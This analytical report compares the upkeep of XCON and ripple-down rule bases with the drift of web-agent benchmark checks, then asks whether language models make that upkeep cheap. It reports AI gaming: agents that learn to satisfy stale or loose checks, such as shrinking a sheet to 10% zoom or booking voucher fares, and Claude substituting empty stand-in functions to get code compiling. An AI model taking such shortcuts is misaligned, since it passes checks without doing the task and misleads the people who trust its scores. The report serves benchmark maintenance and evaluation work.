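Case 41 meets all these conditions and gets diagnosis 11, which is also wrong. The program shows the case beside case 25. Gaines and Compton list three relevant differences: the patient in case 41 is sick, is not recorded as ovulatory, and has an entry in a separate field for borderline TSH. The expert chooses the first difference, and the program adds an exception to the exception that gives diagnosis 15 if the patient is sick.

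On its own, the rule "if the patient is sick, the diagnosis is 15" would give the wrong diagnosis for case 2, where the patient is also sick. But case 2 has a normal TSH, so the program never applies the new rule to it. The expert can therefore write the rule without knowing that case 2 exists, a protection that XCON's maintainers didn't have.

The drawback is that no rule can be understood alone. The new rule applies only when T3 and FTI are low, TSH is high, the patient is sick, and the rules tried earlier did not apply. A large rule base built this way would be hard to read, although the expert seldom needs to read it. The expert can also choose the wrong feature. If sickness was incidental, a later patient will get a wrong diagnosis and the rule will need another exception.

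Compton's group rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 this way with about 550 simpler rules, and the rate of adding rules rose from two a day to ten an hour, which is 40 times as fast over an eight-hour day. Although the subject matter was the same, the comparison overstates the method's advantage because the rebuilders had thousands of past cases and presumably knew much more about the task than the original developers had at the start.

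Laboratory reports often need several comments at once, so later versions try all the exceptions to every rule that holds and can reach several conclusions. This weakens the protection, because a new rule can affect stored cases in other parts of the rule base. In the commercial version described in Pacific Knowledge Systems' manual, *Knowledge Builder Guide Version 8.2* (2021), the software lists the stored cases that a new rule would affect. For each case, the expert either accepts the change or adds a condition to exclude the case.

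### From one hospital to 800 knowledge bases

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which commented on a wide range of chemical tests at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A doctor in specialist training built about 2,000 rules for it, some 200 of them before it went into service. Kang, Compton and Preston say in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* (1998) that the expert needed a programmer only to set up the initial data model.

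PEIRS went out of use because the hospital's new information system could not send it cases and receive its comments, according to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method. The doctor could correct any rule in PEIRS, but correcting rules could not restore this connection.

Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that members of the PEIRS group helped found, sells the method to laboratories. According to the appendix, customers have built more than 800 knowledge bases at over 90 sites, the largest with about 16,000 rules. Pathologists start after a few days' training, whereas DEC's maintainers needed about a year.

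The company also logged what its users did. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters, Lavers and colleagues, 2011) found that experts kept adding knowledge for years and could do so very rapidly "regardless of knowledge base size or age". The median time in the appendix is a minute or two per rule. One knowledge base described there reached 3,000 rules over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or just under two minutes per rule, which is consistent with the median.

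The fall from 28 hours to ten may have happened only because the experts added fewer rules, so the finding about size and age is the relevant evidence on whether rules stayed quick to add. The method's design would lead us to expect that finding, because an expert compares the new case with only a handful of stored ones, however many rules there are elsewhere.

### What the minutes leave out

At two minutes a rule, someone working full time could add more than 50,000 rules a year. XCON's rule base grew by about 56 rules per person-year, so the pathologists look about a thousand times as productive. Most of that gap exists because the XCON figure covers the whole group's work, while the logs time only the last step, after the pathologist has read the report, seen that a comment is wrong and worked out why. The appendix gives this as the reason the times are so short.

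The rules were also smaller. Those in the rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 had 1.3 conditions on average, against about six in XCON.

Pathologists probably spend much longer reading reports than adding rules. According to the appendix, customers generate over 28 million reports a year, and more than 80% go out without a person checking them. With 800 knowledge bases, people check up to about 7,000 reports a year per knowledge base. If each check takes 30 seconds, which is a guess, that is 58 hours a year, compared with ten hours or less for adding rules.

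But the laboratory would have had to check those reports anyway, and more of them without the software. The best argument for letting users maintain the rules is that the person who notices an error is already paid to look for it, knows the right answer, and can put it into the program before moving on. DEC's plant supervisors noticed errors too, but somebody else had to correct them.

The published figures help the company sell its software, and Compton, who discloses a small shareholding in the company, is an author of much of the evidence. Timed logs are still better evidence than the estimates available for XCON, because they don't rely on anyone remembering how long a change took. Selection bias is a larger worry, since laboratories that tried the software and gave up would have contributed little to records of long-term use. Nobody seems to have run an independent trial in which similar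 laboratories maintained the same knowledge by different methods. Compton and colleagues write only that they "assume" experts kept adding knowledge because they needed changes and the software made changes easy.

### How fast laboratory practice changed

Low upkeep could also mean that little was changing. Gaines and Compton made a rare measurement of drift, using 43,472 thyroid cases from late 1979 to early 1990. They split the cases by date into eight equal groups, used a learning program to derive ripple-down rules from each group, and tested the rules on the other groups. The table shows the percentage of later cases that the rules got wrong.

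| Rules learned from | Next group | Two groups later | Three groups later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4.3% | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Group 2 | 5.7% | 9.4% | 13.8% |
| Group 3 | 8.2% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| Group 4 | 6.3% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Group 5 | 3.9% | 4.3% | 3.9% |

Rules from the early groups went out of date quickly. Rules from the fifth group did as well three groups later, perhaps three or four years on, as they did on the next group. Gaines and Compton attribute the main disruption, in 1984, to changes in hospital procedures when work on the expert system began. Thyroid disease presumably stayed much the same throughout, and the rules went out of date mostly because of the hospital's own decisions.

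These are shares of cases, so they can't be set directly against the share of XCON's rules that changed each year. But a rule set that lost almost no accuracy in several years can't have had half its rules go stale annually. DEC's products seem to have changed much faster than thyroid reporting did after 1984, and some of the pathologists' light workload must come from this. (The later diagnoses may also have been easier to predict because GARVAN-ES1 was by then helping to produce them.)

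Laboratories can also change rules when nothing outside has changed. *Auto-Validation with RippleDown* (Compton, 2013), a paper for the company, describes two studies in which experts judged what share of the same reports could go out without review. Their answers ranged from 75% to 95%. A new pathologist might therefore rewrite many comments that the previous one thought correct.

### Changed standards and retired products

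Exceptions work well when a new kind of case turns up and the old conclusions remain right for the old cases, but they work badly when a standard changes. In the pure form of the method, as Richards describes it, experts never delete or change a rule. If 40 rules treat a glucose level above 5.5 as high and the laboratory raises the limit to 5.6, the experts would have to wait until a patient with a reading between the two limits got a wrong comment, then add an exception. They might have to do this 40 times, once for each rule.

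Richards illustrates this with five rules that identify animals as frogs, toads, leopards and so on. If the expert later wants each answer to include the type of animal, such as amphibian or mammal, the single-conclusion version needs an exception to every rule, which brings the total to ten rules.

Pacific Knowledge Systems evidently found the pure form too restrictive, because its manual describes ways around it. Users can name the glucose limit, use that name in their rules and change the number in one place. This does for thresholds what XCON's component database did for facts about parts. Users can also edit the conditions of an old rule, with a check against the stored cases, or replace one comment with another throughout.

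That check is less useful after a standard changes, because the stored cases are a kind of specification and can become outdated too. Each one records an expert's conclusion from when the case arrived, and the new limit may make that conclusion wrong. The software would then flag a correct edit as a conflict, and the expert would have to work out which conflicts were intended.

Rules that mention a retired product only in their conditions are harmless, since no new order will match them. But XCON also had rules that added missing parts to orders. If DEC had withdrawn the H7101 regulator, the rule that added it would have kept adding it. An exception could have substituted the replacement part, but every other rule that added an H7101 would also have needed an exception. Deleting or editing the rules would have been simpler.

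Nobody has published a count of obsolete rules in a ripple-down system. They probably accumulate, because experts act when they see a wrong comment, and a rule that no longer applies to anyone never produces one. There is better evidence that some rules are redundant. Gaines and Compton's learning program accounted for all 9,514 cases in one set with only 174 rules, while experts had built 550 from the same set. In an earlier split of the data, the experts' rules had an error rate of 2.8% on new cases and the learned rules 2.3%, so the extra rules did little harm.

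The program took 154 seconds. Gaines and Compton suggest using it to shrink a rule base that experts have built up over time, which would serve the same purpose as the XCON rewrites with less work. However, it can only use features already recorded in the data, and experts often introduce new ones when they write a rule. It would also learn outdated practice from old cases unless somebody removed or relabelled them.

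### Reports that nobody checks

The method depends on an expert seeing wrong conclusions, but laboratories buy the software partly so that experts can read fewer reports. Compton reports that 185 knowledge bases in 12 laboratories processed over 7.5 million reports between April and September 2011, and released 85.4% of them without a manual check. That percentage measures labour saved and doesn't show how many of the released reports were right.

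The software limits the risk by picking a random sample of each type of report for review. Experts set the sample size after seeing how often they have to correct that type, and the manual advises against releasing more than about 95% automatically. At that level a person sees one report in 20, so if a comment becomes outdated, an average of 19 wrong reports will go out before a reviewer sees one. This takes about ten weeks for a comment that the laboratory uses 100 times a year, and five years for one that it uses four times a year.

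### Whether DEC could have worked this way

A pathologist correcting a laboratory report only has to replace one comment with another. Adding exceptions to XCON would have been harder for DEC's plant staff, who saw its mistakes and often knew the right answer, because XCON produced its output in about a thousand small steps. A supervisor who saw a board in the wrong slot would have had to find the step that went wrong, then store the half-finished configuration from that step as the case for the exception. Correcting that step could have changed every step after it.

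Researchers have built prototypes that use ripple-down rules for configuration, according to Compton's home page, but none of the ten industrial uses in the appendix is a product configurator. The closest warning comes from Erudine, a company that used the method to reproduce the behaviour of old business software. The appendix attributes Erudine's failure mainly to unpaid bills, but includes speculation that some of its projects required such complex outputs that constructing the right answer was a major task in itself.

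Timing would also have been a problem. A laboratory can wait for a wrong comment before correcting its rules, because a pathologist can catch the comment before the report goes out. DEC, like AT&T, had to describe new products before customers ordered them, which plant supervisors could not have done by correcting past orders. DEC could perhaps have used exceptions for special cases found in its plants, but it would still have needed its data collectors.

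## Task checks for web and computer-use agents when the environment changes

A pathologist who reads a wrong comment can immediately correct the rule that produced it. Developers of web agents run them on hundreds of tasks and seldom read every run, so they rely on a task check to separate good runs from bad ones. The check depends on other companies' websites, which change without notice, and an outdated check can keep returning scores that look normal.

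### A flight booking as a formula and as a machine

Suppose the task is to book a refundable flight for less than $400. A specification in linear temporal logic, a common kind of temporal logic, needs three claims. *Booked* is true at a step where a booking goes through, while *refundable* and *under400* describe the fare in that booking. The formula is:

F booked ∧ G (booked → (refundable ∧ under400))

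F means "at some point" and G means "at every point". The first half requires a booking, and the second requires every booking to be refundable and cheap enough. A formula that required only one correct booking would pass an agent that also bought a $900 ticket. The standard logic describes endless sequences of states, so for tasks that finish, people use a finite version, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also covers.

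Formulas get harder to read when the order of steps matters. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which an agent must reach A, then B, then C, and never D. The formula is F(A ∧ X F(B ∧ X F C)) ∧ G ¬D, where X means "at the next step". Software can translate such a formula into a state machine that tracks the agent's progress.

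A reward machine is a state machine that also assigns rewards. It is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards it receives. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines a version with an initial state, an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for irreversible failure. The flight task needs only these three states.

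| Current state | What has just happened | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | No booking | Searching | 0 |
| Searching | A booking that is refundable and under $400 | Done | 1 |
| Searching | Any other booking | Failed | 0 |

This machine stops at the first booking, so unlike the formula it would miss a second, unwanted one.

### A site redesign and a new fare rule

The grounding connects the formula and the machine to the site, since neither refers to web pages. Work such as *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) calls the grounding a labelling function. The invented example below shows how it might read the confirmation page.

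| Claim | What the grounding reads | After a redesign | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| booked | The page address contains "confirmation" | The address contains "trip" instead | Never true |
| refundable | The word "Refundable" beside the fare | The site uses a green icon | Never true |
| under400 | The figure labelled "Total" | That figure leaves out taxes | True for some fares above $400 |

If only the first change happens, the machine stays in its searching state. The second change sends good bookings to the failed state. Both faults should attract attention, because even good runs then score zero. The third is more dangerous, since an agent that pays $430 gets the full reward and nobody has a reason to investigate. A maintainer can repair all three by changing the code that reads the page, without changing the formula.

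Now suppose the airline introduces a fare rule instead: an eligible ticket is refundable only if the traveller also activates refund cover after booking. The agent has an extra step to complete, so the specification needs a new claim, *activated*, and a new formula:

F (booked ∧ F activated) ∧ G (booked → (refundable ∧ under400))

*Refundable* now means the fare is eligible for cover. The reward machine also needs a fourth state, between booking and done. The old specification describes the wrong task, so reading the page differently could not fix it.

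Some policy changes can be handled by changing either a definition or the formula. If the airline starts paying refunds in vouchers, a maintainer could keep the formula and redefine *refundable* as a cash refund, or add a separate claim for cash. Either would work, but someone first has to find out whether the user would accept a voucher. DEC faced a similar choice between editing XCON's component database and editing its rules.

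*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) presents an environment that shows how well goals still apply after a site is redesigned. Ishmam and Marino wrote 231 goals for an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, then gave each site six interfaces in the styles of different periods of the web. Search boxes move, menus appear and disappear, and the page code changes, but the goals and reference answers stay the same in all six. The shop issues a unique code after each order, so a check can use the code to confirm the purchase without reading the layout. However, they deliberately held the data fixed, so the environment has no equivalent of the new fare rule.

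A grounding error can affect everything that follows it. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. It assigns a 60% chance of gold to a cell that is actually worthless. If it treats anything above 50% as gold, it moves on to the delivery stage with no gold to deliver.

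Keeping track of probabilities doesn't fully solve this. If the robot digs twice in the same cell and treats the two readings as independent, its estimate rises from 60% to 84%, though it has learned nothing new. A web grounding that reads the wrong element is worse, because it makes the same mistake on every run, and repeating the test only makes the wrong result look more reliable.

Keeping the grounding in one place is a sensible precaution. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system with a mapping layer that fetches the relevant state from each tool, so the system's formulas don't depend on how a tool stores the information. When a tool changes, maintainers have to update the mapping, but they don't have to search every formula for the old details.

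### How quickly tasks on live websites expire

The best-documented case is Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 web tasks from 2023. About a year after its release, Pan, Kong and colleagues tried to turn 780 of the tasks into a live benchmark and found that 96 (12%) no longer worked (*WebCanvas*, 2024). They had already left out tasks that mentioned dates or times, so the share for the whole collection was probably higher.

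The new benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, had 542 tasks. Over the next three months, seven expired and the recorded steps for another 11 changed. Together these were 3.3% of the tasks, or about 13% a year at the same pace. Repairing a task took about half as much human effort as annotating it originally, so upkeep at that rate would take between 6% and 7% of the original annotation effort each year, plus the time needed to find faults.

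A year later, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks in *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths. The rise from 12% to 47% overstates the decay, because a task can remain possible after its recorded path stops working. They built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. They kept 167 of the original tasks unchanged, rewrote 24, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones.

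Nobody maintains a shared version of WebVoyager, another popular benchmark, which has 643 tasks on 15 live sites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, found that over 75 tasks contain fixed dates. Evaluators therefore move the dates forward themselves, but many don't explain how, and the choice of date affects a task's difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach it. *RMSWeb* (2026) dropped 55 tasks that were still outdated after such edits. *Back to Basics* (2026) dropped 107, some because they were outdated and others because no agent could complete them from the network used in the study.

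Excluding those tasks raised one agent's score in *Back to Basics* from 60.3% on all 643 tasks to 69.2% on the remaining 536, with no change to the agent.

A site that is unreachable from one country may still work from another, so an unreachable site is not necessarily out of date. One agent that Pan and colleagues tested completed 16.5% of tasks through an American internet address and under 9% through a British one.

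*WebFovea* (2026) found the same problems on other sites. Of 100 public tasks, 13 had reference answers that no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years rather than 100. Another 16 sites were unreachable. The agent eventually solved about 55 of the tasks, so many of its failures were due to faults outside its control.

The largest measurement of silent change covers tools rather than web pages. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' calls to services such as legal databases and weather feeds, then repeated the calls later. Of the 938 that completed, 33% gave exactly the same result and 67% a different one. Only 0.4% failed because of an identifiable change in the service. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons, but even if broken services had caused all of those failures, breakages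 would have made up only 26% of the total.

When a call returns a different result, a check that compares the agent's answer with a stored one becomes stale, but a check that the agent looked up today's forecast can still work. Results also varied by subject, with 90% of calls to developer tools giving the same result, compared with 19% for science and health. Kamiński and colleagues don't report how long they waited between recording and repeating the calls, so their figures don't give an annual rate.

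| Items examined | Number | Finding | Time elapsed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web tasks | 780 | 12% expired | About 1 year | Pan and colleagues |
| Mind2Web-Live tasks | 542 | 3.3% expired or changed | 3 months | Pan and colleagues |
| Mind2Web tasks | 650 | 47% invalid or with outdated paths | About 2 years | Xue and colleagues |
| WebVoyager tasks | 643 | 9% outdated despite new dates | About 2 years | *RMSWeb* |
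| Live-site tasks | 100 | 13% with outdated or differently defined answers | Not stated | *WebFovea* |
| Completed tool calls | 938 | 67% with changed results | Not stated | Kamiński and colleagues |

The annual rates we can calculate for whole tasks, 12% to 13%, are well below XCON's 50%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because XCON's counts changes people made, while the task rates count faults people found. Pan and colleagues also chose tasks they expected to last.

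### Checks that were wrong from the start

Drift explains only some of the bad tasks. When Pan and colleagues reduced their 780 tasks to 542, they removed 96 expired tasks and 142 others whose instructions were ambiguous or whose essential steps were hard to define. About 60% of the discarded tasks had therefore been unsuitable from the beginning.

WebArena is a cleaner test because its shops, forums and other sites run from fixed copies, so changes to the sites can't explain a faulty check. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced checks that only searched for a piece of text. On one baseline agent, this reduced the number of good runs marked as failures by about 11%.

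The old checks also passed some runs that should have failed. The documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* describes a task that requires the agent to retrieve data. An agent that only opened the right page could pass the original check without reporting any data.

OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, had both kinds of fault. XLANG Lab, a group at the University of Hong Kong, spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them in April 2024. Fifteen months later, it had collected more than 300 reported issues, and about ten people spent two months fixing them, according to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). If they worked full time, the repairs took about 2,900 hours, which is roughly ten hours per issue and seven times as long as the original checks.

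Some of these faults arose when websites changed. Speedtest.net removed a feature for exporting results, and Apple changed the addresses of its product comparison pages. Others were present from the start. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, but the check could mark an agent down for how it treated the empty line between them.

XLANG Lab doesn't say how many issues fell into each group. A later review by the research group Epoch AI found that only about 10% of OSWorld's 361 tasks relied on live data from the internet. For websites to account for even half of the 300 issues, each of those roughly 36 tasks would have had about four issues. So most of the repair work probably fixed faults in the original tasks and checks, although the July repairs may have reduced the number of live tasks before Epoch AI counted them.

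Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. In one, the stored answer to a calculation was 24.93, while the reviewers got 25.27. In another, the user asks for a rental car from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the check requires noon on both days, a time the user never mentioned.

Original faults should become rarer as people find and fix them, so a large initial repair can save more work over many years than it takes. Drift, however, continues for as long as the site exists. XCON's builders had to deal with both problems, but benchmark developers have often planned for neither. XLANG Lab concluded that it should have planned for much more ongoing maintenance.

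### What the remedies give up

The most direct way to stop drift is to freeze the environment. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), also from XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks and runs its own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. Its developers control the starting state, so a layout change at a real bank can't break a check. But a high score on a frozen bank site doesn't show that an agent can use the real bank's current site. Ishmam and Marino's six interfaces reduce this problem, but only for three sites and for designs people already know about.

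Frozen copies also need upkeep. The copy of Wikipedia in WebArena takes up 89 GB, and *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 tasks because the source file could no longer be downloaded. Kamiński and colleagues freeze their environment by replaying recorded results. This keeps scores comparable, but an agent that makes a valid call that isn't in the recording gets an error and may fail the task.

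Scheduled re-validation keeps tasks on the live site and checks for ones that have stopped working. Pan and colleagues replay each recorded run at intervals and send an alert when a step fails. *PersonaTrail* (2026) describes a similar system that keeps a task if at least three replays reach the recorded final page. If a product has disappeared, maintainers can replace it with another that fits the same user's preferences. Replaying a run takes little compute because it needs no language model.

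But a replay can miss a change that leaves the path intact. A run that reaches the same fare page passes even if the airline has changed what "refundable" means. This is a serious gap if most changes are as easy to miss as those Kamiński and colleagues found. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits its developers to checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals. They plan to switch to automatic checks only once these consistently match the manual ones.

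Repairs also make scores from different dates harder to compare. Epoch AI found that OSWorld's developers had changed about 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 release, so some of the apparent progress after that date may have come from easier or clearer tasks. Archiving every version keeps a record of the changes, but a fair comparison still requires rerunning old agents on the new version.

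A third approach is to check the final state of the database instead of the page. For the flight, the check would look up the reservation and read its fare type and price, so a new icon or page address would not affect the result. *WebArena Verified* does this for tasks that change data. This approach requires access to the server, which an outside developer won't have for a real airline.

The final state also doesn't show the steps the agent took. If an agent buys a $900 ticket, cancels it and then buys the right one, the database may show only the correct booking. The G half of the formula is meant to catch this, and checking it requires a record of the whole run. ServiceNow's checks use a log of the requests between the browser and the server, which keeps the order of actions and doesn't depend on page layout. On a live site, though, the format of those requests can change too.

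Language models can also act as judges. WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues developed, lists the task's key requirements, scores each screenshot for relevance from 1 to 5, and bases its verdict on the most relevant ones. It would probably recognise a green refund icon without any repair. It agreed with human reviewers about 85% of the time, and its estimates of agents' success rates were off by only 3.8 percentage points on average because its errors partly cancel out. Some judges agree with people less often; *WebForge* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o did so 68% of the time.

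With an 85% agreement rate, a judge's verdict is still disputed in roughly one run in seven. A conventional check with a few stale items could be more accurate if somebody repairs it promptly. A judge also can't apply a new fare rule that appears in neither the task nor the screenshots. *OSWorld 2.0* makes a reasonable compromise, using judges for things like the appearance of an edited image and ordinary code for the rest. Judges decide 11.5% of the total score and never more than half of any one task.

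### The cost of slow detection

How often a specification is wrong depends on how long faults last as well as how often they appear. Call each fact, rule or piece of grounding that a task relies on an item. Suppose half of all items go stale in a year, a rate borrowed from XCON's churn, and somebody finds and fixes each one after a month. The share that goes stale in any one month is:

1 − 0.5^(1/12) ≈ 5.6%

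Since each fault lasts a month, about 5.6% of items are stale at any time. (The exact long-run figure is 5.5%, because a stale item can't go stale again until someone fixes it.) The chance that all the items are current in a task that relies on ten independent ones is 0.944^10, or about 56%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other delays and for a rate of 12% a year, close to the one for Mind2Web tasks.

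| Time to find and fix a fault | Stale items at 50% a year | Ten-item tasks fully current | Stale items at 12% a year | Ten-item tasks fully current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.3% | 88% | 0.2% | 98% |
| 1 month | 5.6% | 56% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 3 months | 15.9% | 18% | 3.1% | 73% |
| 1 year | 50% | 0.1% | 12% | 28% |

Maintainers can control how quickly they find faults, though not how often a website changes. At the higher rate, finding faults in a week instead of a month raises the share of fully current tasks from 56% to 88%. A monthly check keeps more tasks current than the one-month row shows, because faults appear throughout the month and last about two weeks on average.

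Longer tasks are more exposed to changes in the environment. *OSWorld 2.0* averages 27 checkpoints per task. If each checkpoint were an independent item on a live site, only about 21% of tasks would be fully current at the higher rate with a one-month delay. This is a good reason to host the sites instead of using live ones.

These results are too pessimistic because they assume that items go stale independently. A single redesign can break the price, fare and confirmation readings together, so stale items tend to cluster in the same tasks. If all ten items in a task went stale together, 94% of tasks would be fully current instead of 56%. Real specifications should fall between these two figures.

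Delays may also be long because the people who find faults have little reason to report them. XLANG Lab found that most users of OSWorld fixed their own copies or changed the tasks without telling the maintainers. XCON's maintainers could learn about faults more dependably, through problem reports from DEC's plants.

### How an agent can learn the error

An agent trained against a stale task check can learn the wrong behaviour. XCON didn't have this problem. Its rules changed only when somebody edited them, so producing a bad diagram from a stale rule didn't make the program more likely to produce another.

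Suppose the flight site starts using "Refundable" for fares refunded in vouchers and "Flexible" for fares refunded in cash. The user wants cash, but the check still tests for the word "Refundable". An agent that tries both fares during training gets a reward only for the voucher fare. Further training raises its score by making it book the wrong fare more often.

The same thing can happen without training when a developer tests several agents and keeps the highest-scoring one. In this invented comparison, 10 of 100 tasks have the stale check.

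| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and passed, on 90 tasks with sound checks | 63 | 60 |
| Correct bookings on the 10 stale tasks | 7 | 0 |
| Passes on the 10 stale tasks | 0 | 10 |
| Tasks actually completed | 70 | 60 |
| Score | 63 | 70 |

Agent A correctly completes ten more tasks than Agent B, but the developer picks Agent B because the errors all favour the agent that buys vouchers. Random errors would mostly have made the comparison less precise. With errors that all favour the same behaviour, the more agents the developer tries, the more likely it is that one of them behaves that way.

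None of the decay studies measured this effect by training an agent against a stale check, so its size in practice is unknown. There is good evidence, though, that checks contain errors an agent could exploit. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which a user finds a spreadsheet's cells too big and asks to zoom out a little. The check only tests whether the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% also passes. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a search for such loopholes before release, carried out partly by having coding agents write tests that try to earn credit without doing the task. Its example is a request for the shortest walking route, where a check that looks only at the stops would accept a driving route.

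A check that was sound at release can later develop the same kind of loophole through drift, so a single audit isn't enough. Once the check is fixed, developers who kept full logs can rescore old runs, as ServiceNow's system allows. But an agent that has learned to buy vouchers will keep buying them until somebody retrains it, so each week of delay in fixing the check can add to the repair work as well as to the number of wrong scores.

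Reading some of the successful runs is an easy safeguard. Developers naturally investigate failures, but that would miss all ten of Agent B's bad bookings, which are among its 70 passes. Someone who read ten of those passes at random would have about an 81% chance of spotting at least one bad booking, provided they knew what "Refundable" now meant on the site.

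## Whether language models make upkeep cheap

XCON's upkeep was expensive because people did it, and DEC took about a year to train each of them. Language models can now edit large programs in days. If they can edit task specifications as quickly, a churn rate of 50% a year might cost very little, and XCON's record would mostly reflect the cost of programmers in the 1980s. Good evidence supports this objection.

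### A 535,000-line rewrite in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the translation took 11 days and about $165,000 of model use at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

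Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers as a guide. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied their corrections. The translated code had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then ran Bun's existing tests and kept repairing the translation until every test passed on all six platforms.

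This speed would have helped DEC as much as the price. DEC made about 60 rule changes a week, so during an 11-day rewrite it would have had to make fewer than 100 changes twice, once in the old version and once in the new one.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has a reason to present the project favourably. But Anthropic's coding agent has run on the new version since June 2026, and according to Sumner hardly anyone noticed the switch.

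### Small repairs for five cents each

Most upkeep consists of small changes, and models do fairly well at those too. In *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 500 cases from 15 Java projects in which a change to a program made a passing test fail and the developers' own repair made it pass again. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 repaired 69% of the tests when given a single prompt, and 72% when the researchers divided the job into four stages.

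Each four-stage attempt cost about five cents, so 3,100 attempts, one for every rule DEC changed in a year, would cost about $160. The attempts involved Java tests rather than XCON rules, and more than a quarter of them failed, but $160 is still far less than a salary. Newer models would presumably fail less often.

The success rate depended heavily on the information GPT-5.4 received. It repaired 31% of cases when given only the error report from the failed test, 64% when Chen and colleagues also provided the changes made to the program's files, and 69% when they added related code that had not changed. They then gave 27 especially hard cases to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex repaired 12 when it searched the old and new programs itself, and 20 when they gave it the same three kinds of information.

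People who write task specifications for another company's website rarely have all three. They may see that a check has failed, but they usually can't compare the old and new code behind the site, so 31% may be a better guide for them than 72%.

### What the old version could settle

When Sumner began translating Bun from Zig to Rust, its developers had already decided what it should do. The Zig version did those things, and the tests contained over 1.3 million checks on one platform alone. The tests were in TypeScript, so they also ran on the Rust version. If the two versions behaved differently, the translation was almost always at fault.

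Claude took shortcuts even with this much to check against. When Sumner asked it to get the code to compile, it replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had to tell the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds. The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed.

One test required Bun to report an error, rather than crash, when a file had 25,000 levels of nesting. The new Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Only someone who knew that the test was meant to prevent a crash could see that it was now wrong.

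A stale task specification creates the same problem on a larger scale, because the specification is what people would normally check against. Suppose again that a flight site starts using "Refundable" for fares it refunds in vouchers. A model could translate the old check into another language without error, and the check would still pass the wrong fare. To find out what is correct now, someone has to consult a source outside the specification, such as the airline's terms or the user's wishes.

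### Four jobs

Upkeep consists of noticing a change, deciding what is now wanted, editing, and verifying the edit. On the flight site, somebody has to notice that the meaning of "Refundable" has changed and find out whether the user would accept a voucher. The edit may then be a single word. They can verify it by running the check on one booking of each kind.

| Job | Who did it at DEC | What models have been shown to do |
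|---|---|---|
| Noticing a change | Engineers and plant supervisors | Respond to a test that has failed |
| Deciding what is now wanted | Engineers, managers and customers | Little, beyond assuming that the new program is right |
| Editing | Rule maintainers | Translate 535,000 lines; repair 72% of broken tests |
| Verifying | Rule maintainers and plant supervisors | Check work well against something a person has already approved |

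The results for editing are strong and will probably improve. They are weaker for web scripts, where a common fault is that a script can no longer find a button or field. *ReproBreak* (2026) is a collection of such faults that researchers can replay, and it lists testing repair by AI agents as a possible use.

Each case in the repair studies began with a failed test, so somebody had already noticed the problem. Many changes don't make anything fail, as the unchanged "Refundable" check shows. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) covers procedures that web agents store and reuse. It separates changes to a page's layout from changes in what happens while a procedure runs. People can repair a stored script after a layout change, but they can't repair it in advance for changes that happen during a run. An agent may also use a procedure that still works but no longer applies to the situation.

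A model could reread an airline's fare terms every morning and report any changes. This would be cheap to run and seems well within current models' abilities. But none of these studies measured how many important changes a model would catch, or how many trivial ones it would report.

### Is the program wrong, or the test?

When a program fails its test, either could be wrong. Chen and colleagues avoided the question by using only cases in which developers had kept the new program and repaired the test. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, changed the test's expected result in about half of its successful repairs. This was reasonable here because the developers had already accepted the program's new behaviour.

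*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent that Meta built to fix failing tests. The study had evaluated the agent only on cases in which a person had fixed the program and left the test alone. In real use, nobody could tell in advance whether the program or the test needed to change. Engineers often complained that the agent undid their latest change to the program when it should have updated the test. Meta added a check that rejected repairs too similar to a simple reversal of the engineer's change.

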